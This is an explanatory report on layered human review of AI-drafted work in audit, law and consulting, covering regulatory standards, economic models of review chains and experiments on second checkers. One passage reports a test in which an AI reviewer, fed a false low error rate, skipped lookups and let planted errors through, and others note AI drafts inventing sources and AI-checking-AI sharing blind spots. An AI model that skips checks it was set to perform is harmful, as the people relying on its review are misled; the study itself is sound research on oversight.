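# Layered human review of AI-assisted work in organisations

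## What layered review is and what AI changes in it

In layered review, work passes through two or more people in turn, each checking what the one below has done. Audit firms, law firms, consultancies, software companies and government departments all use some form of it. Each level is called a tier. The preparer is the person who hands work up for review, whether they wrote it or had AI draft it. Sign-off is the recorded approval by which a reviewer lets the work go forward and accepts responsibility for it.

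Organisations built these review chains around drafts written by people. Generative AI, software that produces text, code or analysis on request, now produces some of the drafts, while people still review and sign them. Auditing is the clearest example of the older arrangement because regulators have written down what reviewers must look at.

### One estimate on its way through an audit

Suppose a company sells on credit and has to estimate how much of the money it is owed customers will never pay. A staff auditor, perhaps a year out of university, tests the estimate. They sort the unpaid invoices by age, compare the estimate with the company's past losses, ask the finance department about the large overdue accounts, and write up the evidence and a conclusion in a file called a workpaper.

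A senior reviews the workpaper first, then a manager. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the audits of US-listed companies. Under its supervision standard, *AS 1201*, both reviewers must judge whether the team member performed and documented the work, whether the procedures met their objectives, and whether the results support the conclusion. The firm decides how to divide the review between them. Usually the senior is closest to the detail and opens the list of invoices, while the manager asks whether the estimate fits what the rest of the team has found. Neither runs the whole test again, because review does not mean reperforming the audit procedures, as Kindy and Udeh note in *Perspectives about audit review notes*.

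How closely a senior reads a junior's work depends partly on trust. Under AS 1201, the extent of supervision depends on the company, the task, the risk of a serious misstatement, and the team member's knowledge, skill and ability. So a senior may read a capable junior's workpaper faster than a struggling junior's. The senior also relies on the junior to speak up, and must direct staff to report any significant issue they find.

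The engagement partner leads the audit and sees much less of the raw evidence. The partner must personally review enough documentation to determine that the team carried out the audit as planned, that its significant judgments were appropriate and that sufficient evidence supports the conclusions in the report. The partner will read the workpaper on the bad-debt estimate if the estimate is large or contentious, but may never open it if the estimate is routine. Other team members can help with supervision, but their help "does not replace or reduce" the partner's responsibility.

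The last reviewer is the engagement quality reviewer, who is not on the team. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1220*, this reviewer must be competent to have led the audit, and in most firms cannot have led either of the two previous audits. They evaluate the team's significant judgments by talking to its members and reading documents, but should not make decisions for the team. They may approve the report only if, after a careful review, they know of no significant deficiency, such as insufficient evidence or a wrong overall conclusion. The firm cannot let the client use the report before that approval. (Amendments to four paragraphs of the standard take effect on 15 December 2026.) Under a parallel standard from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, the quality review does not evaluate whether the whole engagement complies with the rules.

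PCAOB staff regard this final tier as an important safeguard against unsupported audit opinions. But the PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Engagement Quality Reviews* (2023) describes deficiencies including reviewers who lacked the necessary competence and audits that received no quality review.

Each reader up the chain, then, has more experience and sees less of the evidence. The upper tiers mostly read other people's accounts of the work. They also rely on the tiers below, sometimes under instruction. When several firms work on an audit, the lead auditor may have one outside firm supervise another, and under AS 1201 should take that firm's review into account when deciding how much of the work, "if any", to review itself. This is a reasonable way to use scarce partner time, but it means the checks may not be independent. Checks are independent when one reviewer missing an error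 does not make the next more likely to miss it. Two reviewers who each miss one error in five will together miss one in twenty-five if their checks are independent, but still one in five if the second approves whatever the first approved.

### Law firms, consultancies and software teams

A law firm's review chain is usually shorter. Senior lawyers review their juniors' drafts, and most matters have no compulsory reviewer from outside the team. Macfarlanes' *Human-in-the-loop*, a London law firm's account of its own position, treats AI as something like another junior. It says AI can draft, summarise and spot issues, but experienced lawyers must check its output at set points in the workflow. The comparison is useful, but it leaves out that a junior can explain how they produced a draft and will remember the correction next time.

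Consultancies have the widest base of less experienced staff. The Irish Times' *Big Four firms post more job ads for AI specialists than auditors* (2026) describes the traditional structure as a "pyramid", with a few partners over many less experienced staff, and says AI threatens some of the jobs at the bottom. No equivalent of audit standards applies to a consultant's report, so the firm and the client largely decide how much checking it gets.

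In software, the reviewer is often a colleague of similar rank who reads a proposed change before it joins the shared code. Automated tests then run the change. These tests are a form of validation, which means checking work against outside evidence, such as source documents or test results. A senior auditor who traces a figure back to an invoice is also validating. A partner who reads a memo and finds it sensible is not validating it, because the partner has only judged whether it is plausible.

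### What the chain is for

The obvious purpose of layered review is to catch errors. The escape rate, the share of items that still contain an error after the last tier, measures how well it does this. Firms can count the corrections reviewers make far more easily than the errors they miss, so a review process with many corrections may look effective even if its escape rate is high.

Layered review also trains the preparer. Reviewers send work back with written comments, which auditors call review notes, and juniors learn from them what a good file looks like. Kindy and Udeh surveyed 56 American auditors about these notes. Thirty-five had received notes about the reviewer's own preferences and style, more than for any other type, and the fewest had received notes correcting errors such as faulty formulas. Fourteen ranked the style notes as the best for learning, more than chose any other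 type, but the difference was not statistically significant. The respondents were a small paid panel answering from memory, and they reported which types of note they had received, not how many of each. If the pattern holds more widely, much of the teaching is about presentation, which is the part of a draft that AI does most easily.

The remaining purpose is to settle who answers for the result. People often use responsibility, accountability and liability interchangeably, and the audit standards use "responsible" for more than one of them. Responsibility means having a task, as when the staff auditor is responsible for testing the bad-debt estimate. Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can impose consequences. This definition follows Bovens's work on public bodies. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* divides the relationship into stages: a person informs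 a forum about their conduct, the forum can question them and pass judgment, and the person may face consequences. Bovens insists on the last stage because without possible consequences a person is merely supplying information. Legal liability is narrower still, covering only exposure to penalties or damages that a court or regulator can enforce, and it can fall on the firm as well as on any individual.

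In a hierarchy, the people in the middle both give and receive explanations. In an audit, for example, a manager questions the senior and answers to the partner. Outsiders may find it very hard to tell who contributed what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. He describes four ways to assign accountability despite this problem. An outside body can hold the organisation itself to account, start with the person at the top, pick any member to answer for all, or judge each person by their own contribution. Audit rules rely on the second approach by focusing on the engagement partner. Bovens considers the last approach the fairest for punishment, but it works only if somebody can reconstruct who did what.

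A signature shows who is accountable for a decision, but not whether they examined the work. Review is substantive when the reviewer examines the evidence and could change the outcome, and nominal when they approve without an examination that could have changed it. Nominal review can come from laziness, including social loafing, the drop in effort when people share responsibility for a task and individual effort is hard to see. It can also be a sensible response to ignorance. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the recognised right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over a decision. In its model, a superior learns the merits of the available projects with probability *E* and a subordinate learns them with probability *e*. An informed superior picks the project she prefers. If only the subordinate is informed,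 which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, the superior does best to approve his proposal, because she might pick something worse on her own. He then has real authority, although she keeps formal authority. An overloaded superior has less time to learn about each project, so *E* falls and she rubber-stamps more often.

### What changes when AI drafts the work

Auditors first used AI mainly for peripheral tasks, but they are increasingly using it for core audit work. In 2024 some firms told the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, that staff could use it for first drafts of memos and presentations, while others barred it from audit procedures altogether (*Staff Update on Outreach Activities*, 2024). By April 2026 EY had put AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision, into the platform behind 160,000 audits, according to The Paypers' *EY rolls out agentic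 AI in global and MENA audit practice*. The Irish Times' *AI asked ‘better questions’ than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness* (2026) describes a KPMG trial that went further. Alongside a conventional audit, more than 100 agents worked through the accounts of a company in the FTSE 250 index of mid-sized British firms, gathering and analysing data and drafting conclusions. Staff set the agents' objectives, checked their work periodically and challenged their conclusions. A partner signed off the experimental audit, but KPMG did not rely on it for its formal opinion.

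AI's most direct effect is on the volume of drafts, since it makes drafting faster but speeds up checking less, if at all. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a proposed framework for teams that combine people and AI, gives the example of a 20-page report that takes seconds to generate and hours to validate. Spotting a confidently stated mistake takes expertise, so those hours fall on the people whose time the firm hoped to save. If the number of drafts rises without more senior staff to check them, each draft gets less attention, which in Aghion and Tirole's terms means that *E* falls.

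A tidy, well-argued workpaper used to take some effort to write, so a reviewer could treat tidiness as weak evidence of care. AI produces the same finish whether or not anyone has checked the facts. Bara argues that polished AI output therefore gets less scrutiny when it needs more. This is plausible, but he has not tested it, and he leaves field studies of the whole framework to future work. The effect he describes differs from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, because good prose can mislead a reviewer who believes a person wrote it.

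A preparer who uses AI may not understand the work they hand up. Someone who has built an estimate line by line can explain their assumptions and has usually noticed whatever looked odd, while someone who asked AI for a draft and skimmed it may have noticed nothing to report to the senior. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate who has learned nothing prefers to admit it and recommend doing nothing, so any proposal the superior receives shows that the subordinate has learned something. With AI, an uninformed subordinate can send up a proposal that looks just like an informed one, and a superior who approves it is relying on knowledge that nobody in the chain has.

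Finally, the reviewer may not know that AI was involved. Several firms told the PCAOB in 2024 that their review policies had not changed, that the person who used the tool still answered for the result, and that supervisors should apply the same diligence as to any other work. But AI drafts can contain particular kinds of error, such as invented sources, and a reviewer who does not know to look for them may check the wrong things. The AI text may also come from the client rather than the preparer. The head of the accounting firm MHA told City AM for *AI-enhanced deception* that clients' finance teams increasingly use AI to draft explanations and technical papers for their auditors, so some AI text is in the evidence before the first tier of review begins. And if a reviewer checks a draft with the same model that wrote it, the model may miss the same errors again, and the checks are no longer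 independent.

These mechanisms come without estimates of their size, and other effects work in the opposite direction. KPMG's UK head of audit said that the agents sometimes went deeper than the human team, although a person had to step in when one agent failed to match a set of regulations to the company's documents. KPMG was judging its own product and published no error rates, but AI drafts could well contain fewer mistakes than a tired junior's. The outcome depends on how these effects combine. In an invented example, a team produces 100 memos a month, one in ten contains an error, and review misses a fifth of the faulty ones, so two bad memos get out. If AI doubles the output and halves the share of faulty memos, but hurried reviewers miss two-fifths of them, four bad memos get out, even though the escape rate is still 2 per cent. Slightly different numbers would make AI look like a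 clear gain.

*Automated auditors*, published by Raconteur in 2025, reported that a review by the UK's audit regulator found none of the six largest firms had a formal process for measuring how AI affected audit quality. Evidence on layered review therefore has to come from elsewhere for now. The first question is whether an extra tier lowers the escape rate once AI has drafted the work, and by how much when the tiers rely on one another. The second is who answers for an error that gets through. The regulator's position is that "the auditor remains accountable" whatever the technology, but that rule does not give the accountable person the time or the information to check. If they lack both, real authority may have passed to the junior who wrote the prompt, or to nobody. The third question, which will take longest to answer, is how future reviewers will learn to spot errors. Today's reviewers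 learned partly by making errors and having a senior send the work back. It is not obvious how people who mostly submit AI drafts will acquire the same skill, or whether firms will hire enough of them to find out.

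## Theoretical models of review chains

An extra tier lowers the escape rate only by catching errors that the tiers below it missed, so its effect depends on why those tiers missed them. Suppose a firm produces 1,000 documents, 100 of which contain one error each, and every reviewer catches 60 per cent of the errors they see. If the reviewers' misses are independent, the first leaves 40 errors (an escape rate of 4 per cent of documents), the second leaves 16 (1.6 per cent) and the third leaves about 6 (0.6 per cent). In general, *n* independent tiers that each catch a share *p* of the errors they see leave a share (1 − *p*)ⁿ uncaught.

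Now suppose that 20 of the 100 errors are invisible to every reviewer, perhaps because AI invented some sources and nobody in the chain looks them up. Each reviewer working alone still catches 60 of the 100 errors, which is 75 per cent of the 80 visible ones. The first reviewer leaves 40 errors, as before, but 20 of those are invisible. The second catches 15 of the 20 visible ones and leaves 25 errors in total, and the third leaves about 21. Further tiers cannot bring the total below 20.

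| Tiers | Errors left if misses are independent | Errors left if 20 are invisible to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 16 | 25 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 21.3 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 20.3 |

A firm that tested its reviewers one at a time could not tell these two situations apart, because each reviewer scores 60 per cent in both. It would have to plant known errors and see whether the same ones get past several people. Invisible errors are the extreme case. Whenever some errors are harder for everyone to catch, two equally good reviewers will both miss more than (1 − *p*)² of all errors, and the excess equals the variance, across errors, in a reviewer's chance of catching them. Here that variance is 0.09, so the two reviewers both miss 25 errors per 100 instead of 16.

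A weaker reviewer can therefore be the better addition. A second reviewer who catches half of all errors, independently of the first, leaves 20 errors after two tiers, while the 60 per cent reviewer with the shared blind spot leaves 25. A junior who opens every cited source may thus catch more of the remaining errors than a second partner who reads for sense.

Two tiers of review can also catch fewer errors than one. If each reviewer relaxes because the other is there, and both catch rates fall below about 37 per cent, more than 40 of every 100 errors get through. How much reviewers relax in practice, through social loafing or for other reasons, has to be measured by experiment.

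Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, apply the same multiplication to one worker who checks an AI draft over several rounds, and they make the chance of catching an error depend on effort. In their example, effort *x* in a round catches an error with probability 1 − e^(−α*x*), where α measures how good the worker is at spotting AI's mistakes. Splitting a fixed amount of effort equally over any number of rounds then catches exactly as much as using it all in one round. If the same holds for a chain, three equally skilled reviewers with ten minutes each catch no more than one reviewer with thirty. Extra tiers help if they add time or a reviewer who looks in different places.

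### Requiring two approvals

Reviewers can also reject good work, and each extra approval required gives someone another chance to do so. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) modelled this mistake together with that of accepting bad work. They compared two ways of arranging a pair of screeners who assess proposed projects. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if both approve it, and the upper screener sees only what the lower one has passed. In a polyarchy, a project needs only one approval, so one screener can still pass what the other has rejected.

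If each screener approves a project with probability *p*, the hierarchy approves it with probability *p*² and the polyarchy with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)². Suppose a screener approves good projects with probability 0.8 and bad ones with probability 0.3. The hierarchy then approves 64 per cent of the good projects and 9 per cent of the bad, while the polyarchy approves 96 per cent of the good and 51 per cent of the bad. In the discussion-paper version, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) show that the difference between these two probabilities is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never negative, so the polyarchy accepts at least as many projects of every kind as the hierarchy does.

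Which arrangement is better depends on the mix of projects and the losses from mistakes. With these approval rates, a polyarchy approves 32 more of every 100 good projects than a hierarchy does, and 42 more of every 100 bad ones. If a bad project loses as much as a good one gains, the hierarchy is better unless more than about 57 per cent of projects are good. If a bad project loses ten times as much, that threshold rises to about 93 per cent. The tenfold loss is a reasonable assumption for an audit opinion or a court filing, but not for an internal slide deck. AI could weaken the case for a second approval by raising the share of sound drafts, or strengthen it by producing more plausible but flawed drafts.

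*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extends the comparison to longer chains and adds a cost for each evaluation. With the same approval rates, a three-level hierarchy approves fewer than 3 per cent of bad projects but only 51 per cent of good ones. It accepts the same projects as a three-member committee that must be unanimous, but costs less because each level evaluates only what the level below has approved. With two people and equal numbers of good and bad projects, a committee makes 200 evaluations per 100 projects and a hierarchy makes 155.

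The case for extra approvals is stronger in a review chain than in Sah and Stiglitz's model. Reviewers send a rejected workpaper back for correction, so wrongly rejecting a good one causes a delay and some irritation, whereas the organisation in the model loses the project.

Sah and Stiglitz's other assumptions make the chain look better than it is. The screeners are identical, their judgments are independent given the project's quality, and each passes on only a yes or a no. Their error rates are also the same at every position in the chain, although Sah and Stiglitz accept that the structure will generally affect when a screener says yes. If half the projects are good to begin with, 73 per cent of those that reach the upper screener are good, because the lower one has already removed most of the bad ones. A sensible upper screener who knew this would approve more readily, and the 9 per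 cent would rise.

### Passing up only the exceptions

Sending every item up the whole chain takes up a lot of the most experienced people's time. Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, published in 2000, describes an organisation in which workers handle the problems they can and pass the rest up. Because acquiring knowledge takes effort, workers learn to solve the common problems and leave the rare ones to specialists above them. Each question takes some of a specialist's time, even if the specialist does not know the answer. The most efficient arrangement is a pyramid, with each layer smaller than the one below and handling rarer problems.

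Suppose each worker faces one problem a day, solves 80 per cent of these problems and takes the rest to a manager, who spends a quarter of a day on each. Twenty workers then bring the manager an average of four problems a day, which take up the whole day. If better tools let the workers solve 90 per cent of problems, the same manager can support 40 workers.

All of this depends on workers knowing when they are stuck. Suppose the original 20 workers start using AI, and it gives them convincing wrong answers to half of the problems they used to pass to their manager. The manager now gets two questions a day instead of four, and two wrong answers a day leave the firm without the manager being asked about them. To the manager, this looks exactly like the improvement from 80 to 90 per cent, and the firm may respond by giving the manager more people to supervise.

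Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs extend Garicano's framework in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*. They model AI as agents that all have the same level of knowledge and whose number is limited only by computing power. Autonomous agents can work on problems themselves, while non-autonomous ones can only advise people. In the model, basic autonomous AI takes over routine problems and moves people towards solving the exceptions, while advanced autonomous AI takes over specialised problem solving and moves people into routine work. The most knowledgeable people gain most from autonomous AI, and the least knowledgeable gain most from non-autonomous AI.

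The basic case resembles a firm whose seniors used to answer juniors' questions and now handle whatever the AI could not finish. But Ide and Talamàs keep Garicano's assumption that failed attempts are recognisable. An agent that fails without any sign of it does not escalate the problem, so management by exception needs a separate check on unflagged work.

### When drafts arrive faster than reviewers can check them

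Each check takes a reviewer's time, and delays grow long before that time runs out. In the simplest queueing model, items arrive at random, review times vary randomly around an average, and items stay until they are reviewed. With one reviewer, the average time from arrival to clearance is 1/(μ − λ) days, where μ is the average number of items the reviewer can check in a day and λ is the average number that arrive. If the reviewer can check ten items a day and eight arrive, an item takes half a day on average. If 9.5 arrive, it takes two days, and an average of 19 items are waiting or under review, even though the reviewer still has a little spare capacity. If AI doubles arrivals from eight to 16 a day, the backlog grows by six items a day and reaches about 120 after 20 working days.

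If the firm adds a second reviewer to share the queue of 16 items a day, the two clear each item in a little over a quarter of a day. Placing the new reviewer in a tier above the old one does not reduce the backlog, because every item must still pass through the old reviewer first.

Deadlines usually rule out a backlog of 120 items, so the reviewer speeds up. To restore a half-day turnaround with 16 items arriving a day, they would have to check 18 a day, cutting each review from 48 minutes to about 27 in an eight-hour day. Under the effort formula in Huang and colleagues' example, a reviewer who caught 60 per cent of errors in 48 minutes would catch about 40 per cent in 27. Turnaround would recover, but about 50 per cent more errors would get through that tier. In this model, steadier arrivals would shorten waits and bunching at month-end would lengthen them, but neither would change the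 limit of ten reviews a day at 48 minutes each.

Aghion and Tirole's model shows who decides once a superior is this busy. Suppose the subordinate's chance of learning the merits of the projects, *e*, is 0.6, and overload cuts the superior's chance, *E*, from 0.5 to 0.2. The share of decisions the superior makes on her own information then falls from 50 per cent to 20 per cent. The share in which she approves the subordinate's proposal because she has not learned the merits herself rises from 30 per cent to 48 per cent. In the remaining 32 per cent, neither knows enough to act. The organisation chart stays the same because she still signs everything.

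Aghion and Tirole see a benefit in this as well as a loss. A subordinate whose proposals usually survive has more reason to learn about the projects, so *e* rises as *E* falls, and a busy superior gets more initiative in exchange for less control. The superior benefits from this exchange if the two want roughly the same things. But if the subordinate sends up AI drafts without learning anything, the superior has less control and gets no extra initiative.

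### The preparer's decision to check

Huang and colleagues also model the preparer's choices. A worker decides how much of a task to delegate to AI and how hard to check the result, and redoes the task if they find an error. If the worker alone succeeds with probability *p*w, the AI alone succeeds with probability *p*a, and checking catches an AI error with probability φ, a delegated task succeeds with probability *p*a + (1 − *p*a)φ*p*w. The worker weighs this probability against their own time and share of the gains and losses. The institution usually has more at stake in the outcome and bears only part of the worker's effort.

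Their illustrative example shows how the worker's interests can diverge from the institution's. The worker gets 75 per cent of tasks right by hand, and AI gets 65 per cent right. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure. The institution gains 14 or loses 12, and also subtracts 0.3 times the worker's effort from its payoff. Suppose doing the task by hand takes effort equivalent to a loss of 2, and the worker is too poor at spotting AI errors for checking to be worthwhile. Working by hand then gives the worker an average payoff of 2.5, while passing on the AI's answer unread gives 3.1, so they pass it on. This lowers the institution's average payoff from 6.9 to 4.9, even though nobody is careless or misinformed.

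Better AI can make some workers less accurate. If doing the task by hand takes only 1 unit of effort, the same poor checker prefers to do it by hand when the AI is right 65 per cent of the time. If the AI improves to 70 per cent, they delegate the task without checking the result, and their accuracy falls from 75 per cent to 70 per cent.

Workers switch abruptly because their payoff changes linearly with the share of work they delegate, so they do best by delegating everything or nothing. They therefore follow one of three patterns: doing the task by hand, delegating and checking, or delegating without checking. Two people with nearly the same skill can follow different patterns. Adding a penalty term that rises steeply with the amount delegated makes the switch gradual, but unchecked delegation still harms the institution in the same way.

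To show how a firm might estimate these quantities, Huang and colleagues used records of one clinician reading 38 chest X-rays. The clinician was fully right on 44.7 per cent of cases alone, the AI on 36.8 per cent, and the clinician with the AI on 39.5 per cent. With the AI, the clinician took about a third less time. The fitted model implies that the clinician caught only 9 per cent of the AI's errors, despite spending most of that time checking. The calculation leaves out cases in which the clinician overruled a correct AI answer, and Huang and colleagues present it as an illustration, not a test.

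The model has no second tier of review. Adding one would probably make preparers check less if a mistake has milder consequences for them when a senior finds it than when a client does, because the worker in the model checks less when there is less to lose. In the simulations, checked delegation is more common when a firm can observe checking and reward it directly, but most firms see only the finished draft.

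### Which work is worth checking

A firm's leaders face the same trade-off when they decide how much to spend on checking. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of automating each task in an economy with the cost of verifying it. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can.) The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying it is *w* × *t*/*S*, where *w* is the expert's wage, *t* is the time until anyone finds out whether the result was right, and *S* is the expert's experience.

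In Catalini and colleagues' model, a firm automates a task if automation costs less than the wage, and it can afford to verify the result if verification costs less than its checking budget. These two conditions sort tasks into four groups. Tasks that are cheap to automate and affordable to check are in what they call the safe industrial zone. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check are in the runaway risk zone. People still do the tasks in the other two groups, and the firm can afford to check the results in only one of them.

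Time to feedback has the largest effect on the formula's result. A compiler rejects faulty code in milliseconds, while a corporate strategy may take years to fail. The model multiplies the approver's wage by that whole period, even if they read the strategy in an hour, because they remain responsible for it throughout. By this reasoning, senior staff at a consultancy may be unable to validate much of what they sign, however conscientious they are.

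More experienced reviewers check faster, but each check costs more if their wages rise faster than their speed. For example, if speed is proportional to experience and wages grow with the 1.5th power of experience, doubling a reviewer's experience raises the cost of a check by about 41 per cent. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to ration expert checking through sampling and triage, and to concentrate experts where liability is high. In their model, automation also shrinks the supply of experienced people by removing the routine work on which they trained.

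Using AI to check AI cuts the measured cost of verification, so more work appears to be verified. Catalini and colleagues add a large penalty for errors that the checker and drafter have in common (their shared blind spot), so true quality can fall while the measured proportion of verified work does not. They assume the size of this penalty rather than estimating it.

The results depend heavily on several assumptions. Catalini and colleagues take wages, checking budgets and the growth of computing power as given in the core model, and only sketch many of the extensions. They also assume that unverified AI work adds nothing to productive capacity. A correct memo is useful whether or not anyone has checked it, so the model probably overstates the loss from leaving low-stakes work unchecked.

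### How long to check, and a test on an AI reviewer

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, calculates how many minutes a reviewer should spend checking a draft. The model assumes that a draft contains at most one error that matters, that the chance of missing it falls exponentially with checking time, and that a repaired draft is sound. The reviewer commits to a checking time in advance and counts the full downstream loss from a missed error. If finding an error takes κ minutes on average, repairing it takes *R* minutes and missing it causes a loss of *c* minutes, checking is worthwhile only when the chance that the draft contains an error exceeds κ/(*c* − *R*).

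With κ at 5, *R* at 10 and *c* at 600, that threshold is about 0.85 per cent. A reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each draft if the error rate is 10 per cent, and less than a minute if it is 1 per cent. In both cases errors get through at the same rate of 0.85 per cent, because the reviewer stops when further searching is no longer worthwhile. Better AI therefore shortens review but does not lower the rate of missed errors until its own error rate falls below the threshold, when checking stops altogether. Making drafts easier to check does reduce missed errors, because it lowers κ.

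Lijo considers only one reviewer, but the analysis can be extended to a chain. If a senior has already checked a draft down to the threshold, a manager with the same skills and stakes has almost nothing left worth looking for, so the efficient choice would be to approve the draft more or less unread. The manager has a reason to search if they can see errors that the senior cannot, or if they have more at stake from an escaped error. At ten times the senior's stakes, they should spend roughly another 12 minutes searching.

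When the true error rate is well above the threshold, a reviewer who trusts the draft too much, believing the rate to be a tenth of its true value, saves about 12 minutes per draft but misses ten times as many errors. Once the losses from those errors are included, the net loss is 33.5 minutes. The formulas for checking time and missed errors assume an exponential search, but the weaker result that over-trust cannot lengthen checking or reduce missed errors holds for any search pattern.

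Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. It checked one-page briefs, each with nine figures from three companies' quarterly filings. Some briefs contained a single planted error. The reviewer could look up one line of a filing at a time, and was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Looking up all nine lines therefore saved time on average when more than 4.5 per cent of briefs contained an error.

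When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose. In 96 per cent of reviews it looked up either nothing or everything, switching from one to the other at an error rate of about 4.5 per cent, whereas the model predicts a gradual increase. Nine lookups caught every planted error, so there was no minimum share of errors that a thorough search misses.

In 40 briefs with a true error rate of 30 per cent, Lijo told the reviewer that the rate was 3 per cent. The reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and wrong figures got through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Under the stated time values, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to escaped errors. Also telling the reviewer to treat the track record as unverified barely helped. The reviewer corrected the figure whenever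 it looked up a line that exposed an error, so all the failures came from lookups it did not make.

Lijo's study is good evidence that a false track record can stop one AI system from checking, but weak evidence about people. He used one reviewer model, wrote the penalties into its instructions and planted the errors himself, and the study was too small to detect anything but large effects. An auditor has no stated penalty for a missed error and may be uneasy about signing something unread.

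The test also produced a case where review was a waste. The cheaper Claude model that drafted the briefs made no errors of its own in 140 attempts. In 20 briefs, the reviewer knew nothing about the drafter, checked every line and corrected nothing. Drafting and review together cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the brief alone, and took 3.2 times as long. By Lijo's calculation, about 67 consecutive clean drafts would justify skipping review at these stakes, and about 350 at the 0.85 per cent threshold. Those drafts would have to be for the same kind of task, and someone would have to check each one thoroughly.

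## Laboratory and hospital studies of a second checker

Psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin have run experiments on how much less effort people put into checking when someone else is checking the same work. Participants did a checking task alone or with a partner, and the psychologists recorded what they checked and what they missed. None of the tasks was office work, but the experimenters knew where every error was, whereas a firm reviewing its own memos does not.

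### Two people watching the same machine

*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) describes an experiment in a simulated chemical plant control room. Each of 36 participants, nearly all students, did three jobs at once for 48 minutes. They ordered chemicals, which took some mental arithmetic, operated the valves of a cooling system and monitored an automated process. The monitoring screen showed the state of a reaction chamber, such as "temperature high", and the action the automation was about to take. Participants could check the automation by clicking on two readings. The experimenters told them that it was reliable but not perfect. Some participants monitored the process alone. The others believed that a partner at the next desk was monitoring it too and that only the pair's joint result would count.

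People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 cases. People with a partner checked 85, about a quarter fewer. Together, the two partners covered an average of 125, counting every case that at least one of them checked. Two people working independently, each checking as much as the solo participants, would have covered about 137. Because partners checked less, the pairs achieved only about half of the possible gain over one person working alone. That gain, from 112 to 125 cases, was not statistically significant.

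The solo participants checked slightly more as the session went on, while those with partners checked slightly less. Yet the two groups reported similar motivation afterwards. The automation never failed, so the experiment measured how much people checked but not how many errors they missed.

Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel had already run a similar experiment in 2013. Cymek and colleagues report that, in that experiment, people with a partner checked less and were more likely to miss a failure. The experiment could not show whether the pair as a whole did better than one person, because people working alone checked so thoroughly that a partner had almost nothing to add.

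Research on aircrews had raised the same doubt earlier. Skitka and colleagues (2000) studied two errors that automation bias can cause, which are following a wrong instruction from an automated system and missing a problem because the system has not flagged it. Pairs were no less prone to either error than individuals, and a follow-up by Mosier and colleagues (2001) found a similar result. Skitka and colleagues did not measure how much each person checked, so loafing is only one possible explanation. Both crew members may also have trusted the same faulty display, and then a second person would add little however hard they tried.

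In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Cymek then tested whether expecting individual feedback would remedy this, this time with automation that did fail. Some participants worked alone. Others had a partner and either believed that only the team's performance would be evaluated or expected feedback on their own performance after the session. Partnered participants who expected no individual feedback found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone, and the two partners together did no better than one person. Those who expected individual feedback checked about as much as people working alone, and their pairs found more failures than individuals did.

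Participants were to get the feedback only after the experiment, so it cannot have taught anyone to check better. It worked by changing what they expected. According to the standard theory of social loafing (Karau and Williams, 1993), people put effort into a joint task only as far as they expect their own effort to bring about something they value. If only the pair's score counts, nobody can trace a missed failure to one partner, and a check by either earns both the same credit. Individual feedback makes each person's misses visible again.

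In most review chains, a senior sees a junior's mistakes and sends the work back, but nobody routinely tells the senior which errors they let through. A firm could provide this feedback by having someone re-examine a sample of approved files. Cymek's result suggests that just expecting this check might make reviewers more careful.

### Checking after someone else has checked

Unlike partners in a control room, who watch at the same time, reviewers in a chain work in turn, and the later ones usually know what the earlier ones decided. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes two experiments on this arrangement that Cymek and Manzey published in 2022. Participants again had three jobs, one of which was to check the quality of chemical products. They did this check alone, as the first of two people, or as the second. In one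 experiment the second check was blinded, meaning that the second checker could not see the first one's verdicts. In the other, the second checker received them.

In the blinded experiment, people in both positions checked as much as people working alone. When second checkers could see the verdicts of a very reliable partner, they checked much less and missed more of the defects that the partner had overlooked than people working alone did. They did not put the saved effort into the job that was theirs alone, so a shortage of time does not fully explain the drop. First checkers kept up their effort, perhaps because they knew that someone would see their verdicts. Pairs in both experiments still found more defects than individuals, so the second check was worth having.

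Cymek describes an older experiment, closer to office work, in which Conte and Jacobs (1997) had people look for errors in a document. Second readers spent less time on the document and missed more errors when a highly reliable person had already reviewed it, but not when the first reviewer was less reliable.

Cymek's 2024 experiments removed the competing tasks. Participants searched 320 mammogram-like images for a letter E hidden in visual noise among Fs. One image in ten contained an E. Participants used the mouse to move a small window that sharpened parts of the blurred images, which let Cymek record how much of each image they uncovered and for how long. Images appeared four at a time, and a coloured frame warned participants when they had spent more than 36 seconds on a set.

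The first of these experiments was blinded and had 60 participants. Neither first nor second checkers reduced their effort. People working alone found 40 per cent of the letters. Pairs found 71 per cent, slightly more than the 64 per cent expected from two people searching independently. Pairs also raised more false alarms, 3 per 320 images compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

The misses in this task seem to have been close to independent, probably because people overlooked letters through haste. Several participants found each letter, so the task contained no errors that every reviewer misses. A second reader would have helped much less with errors of that kind.

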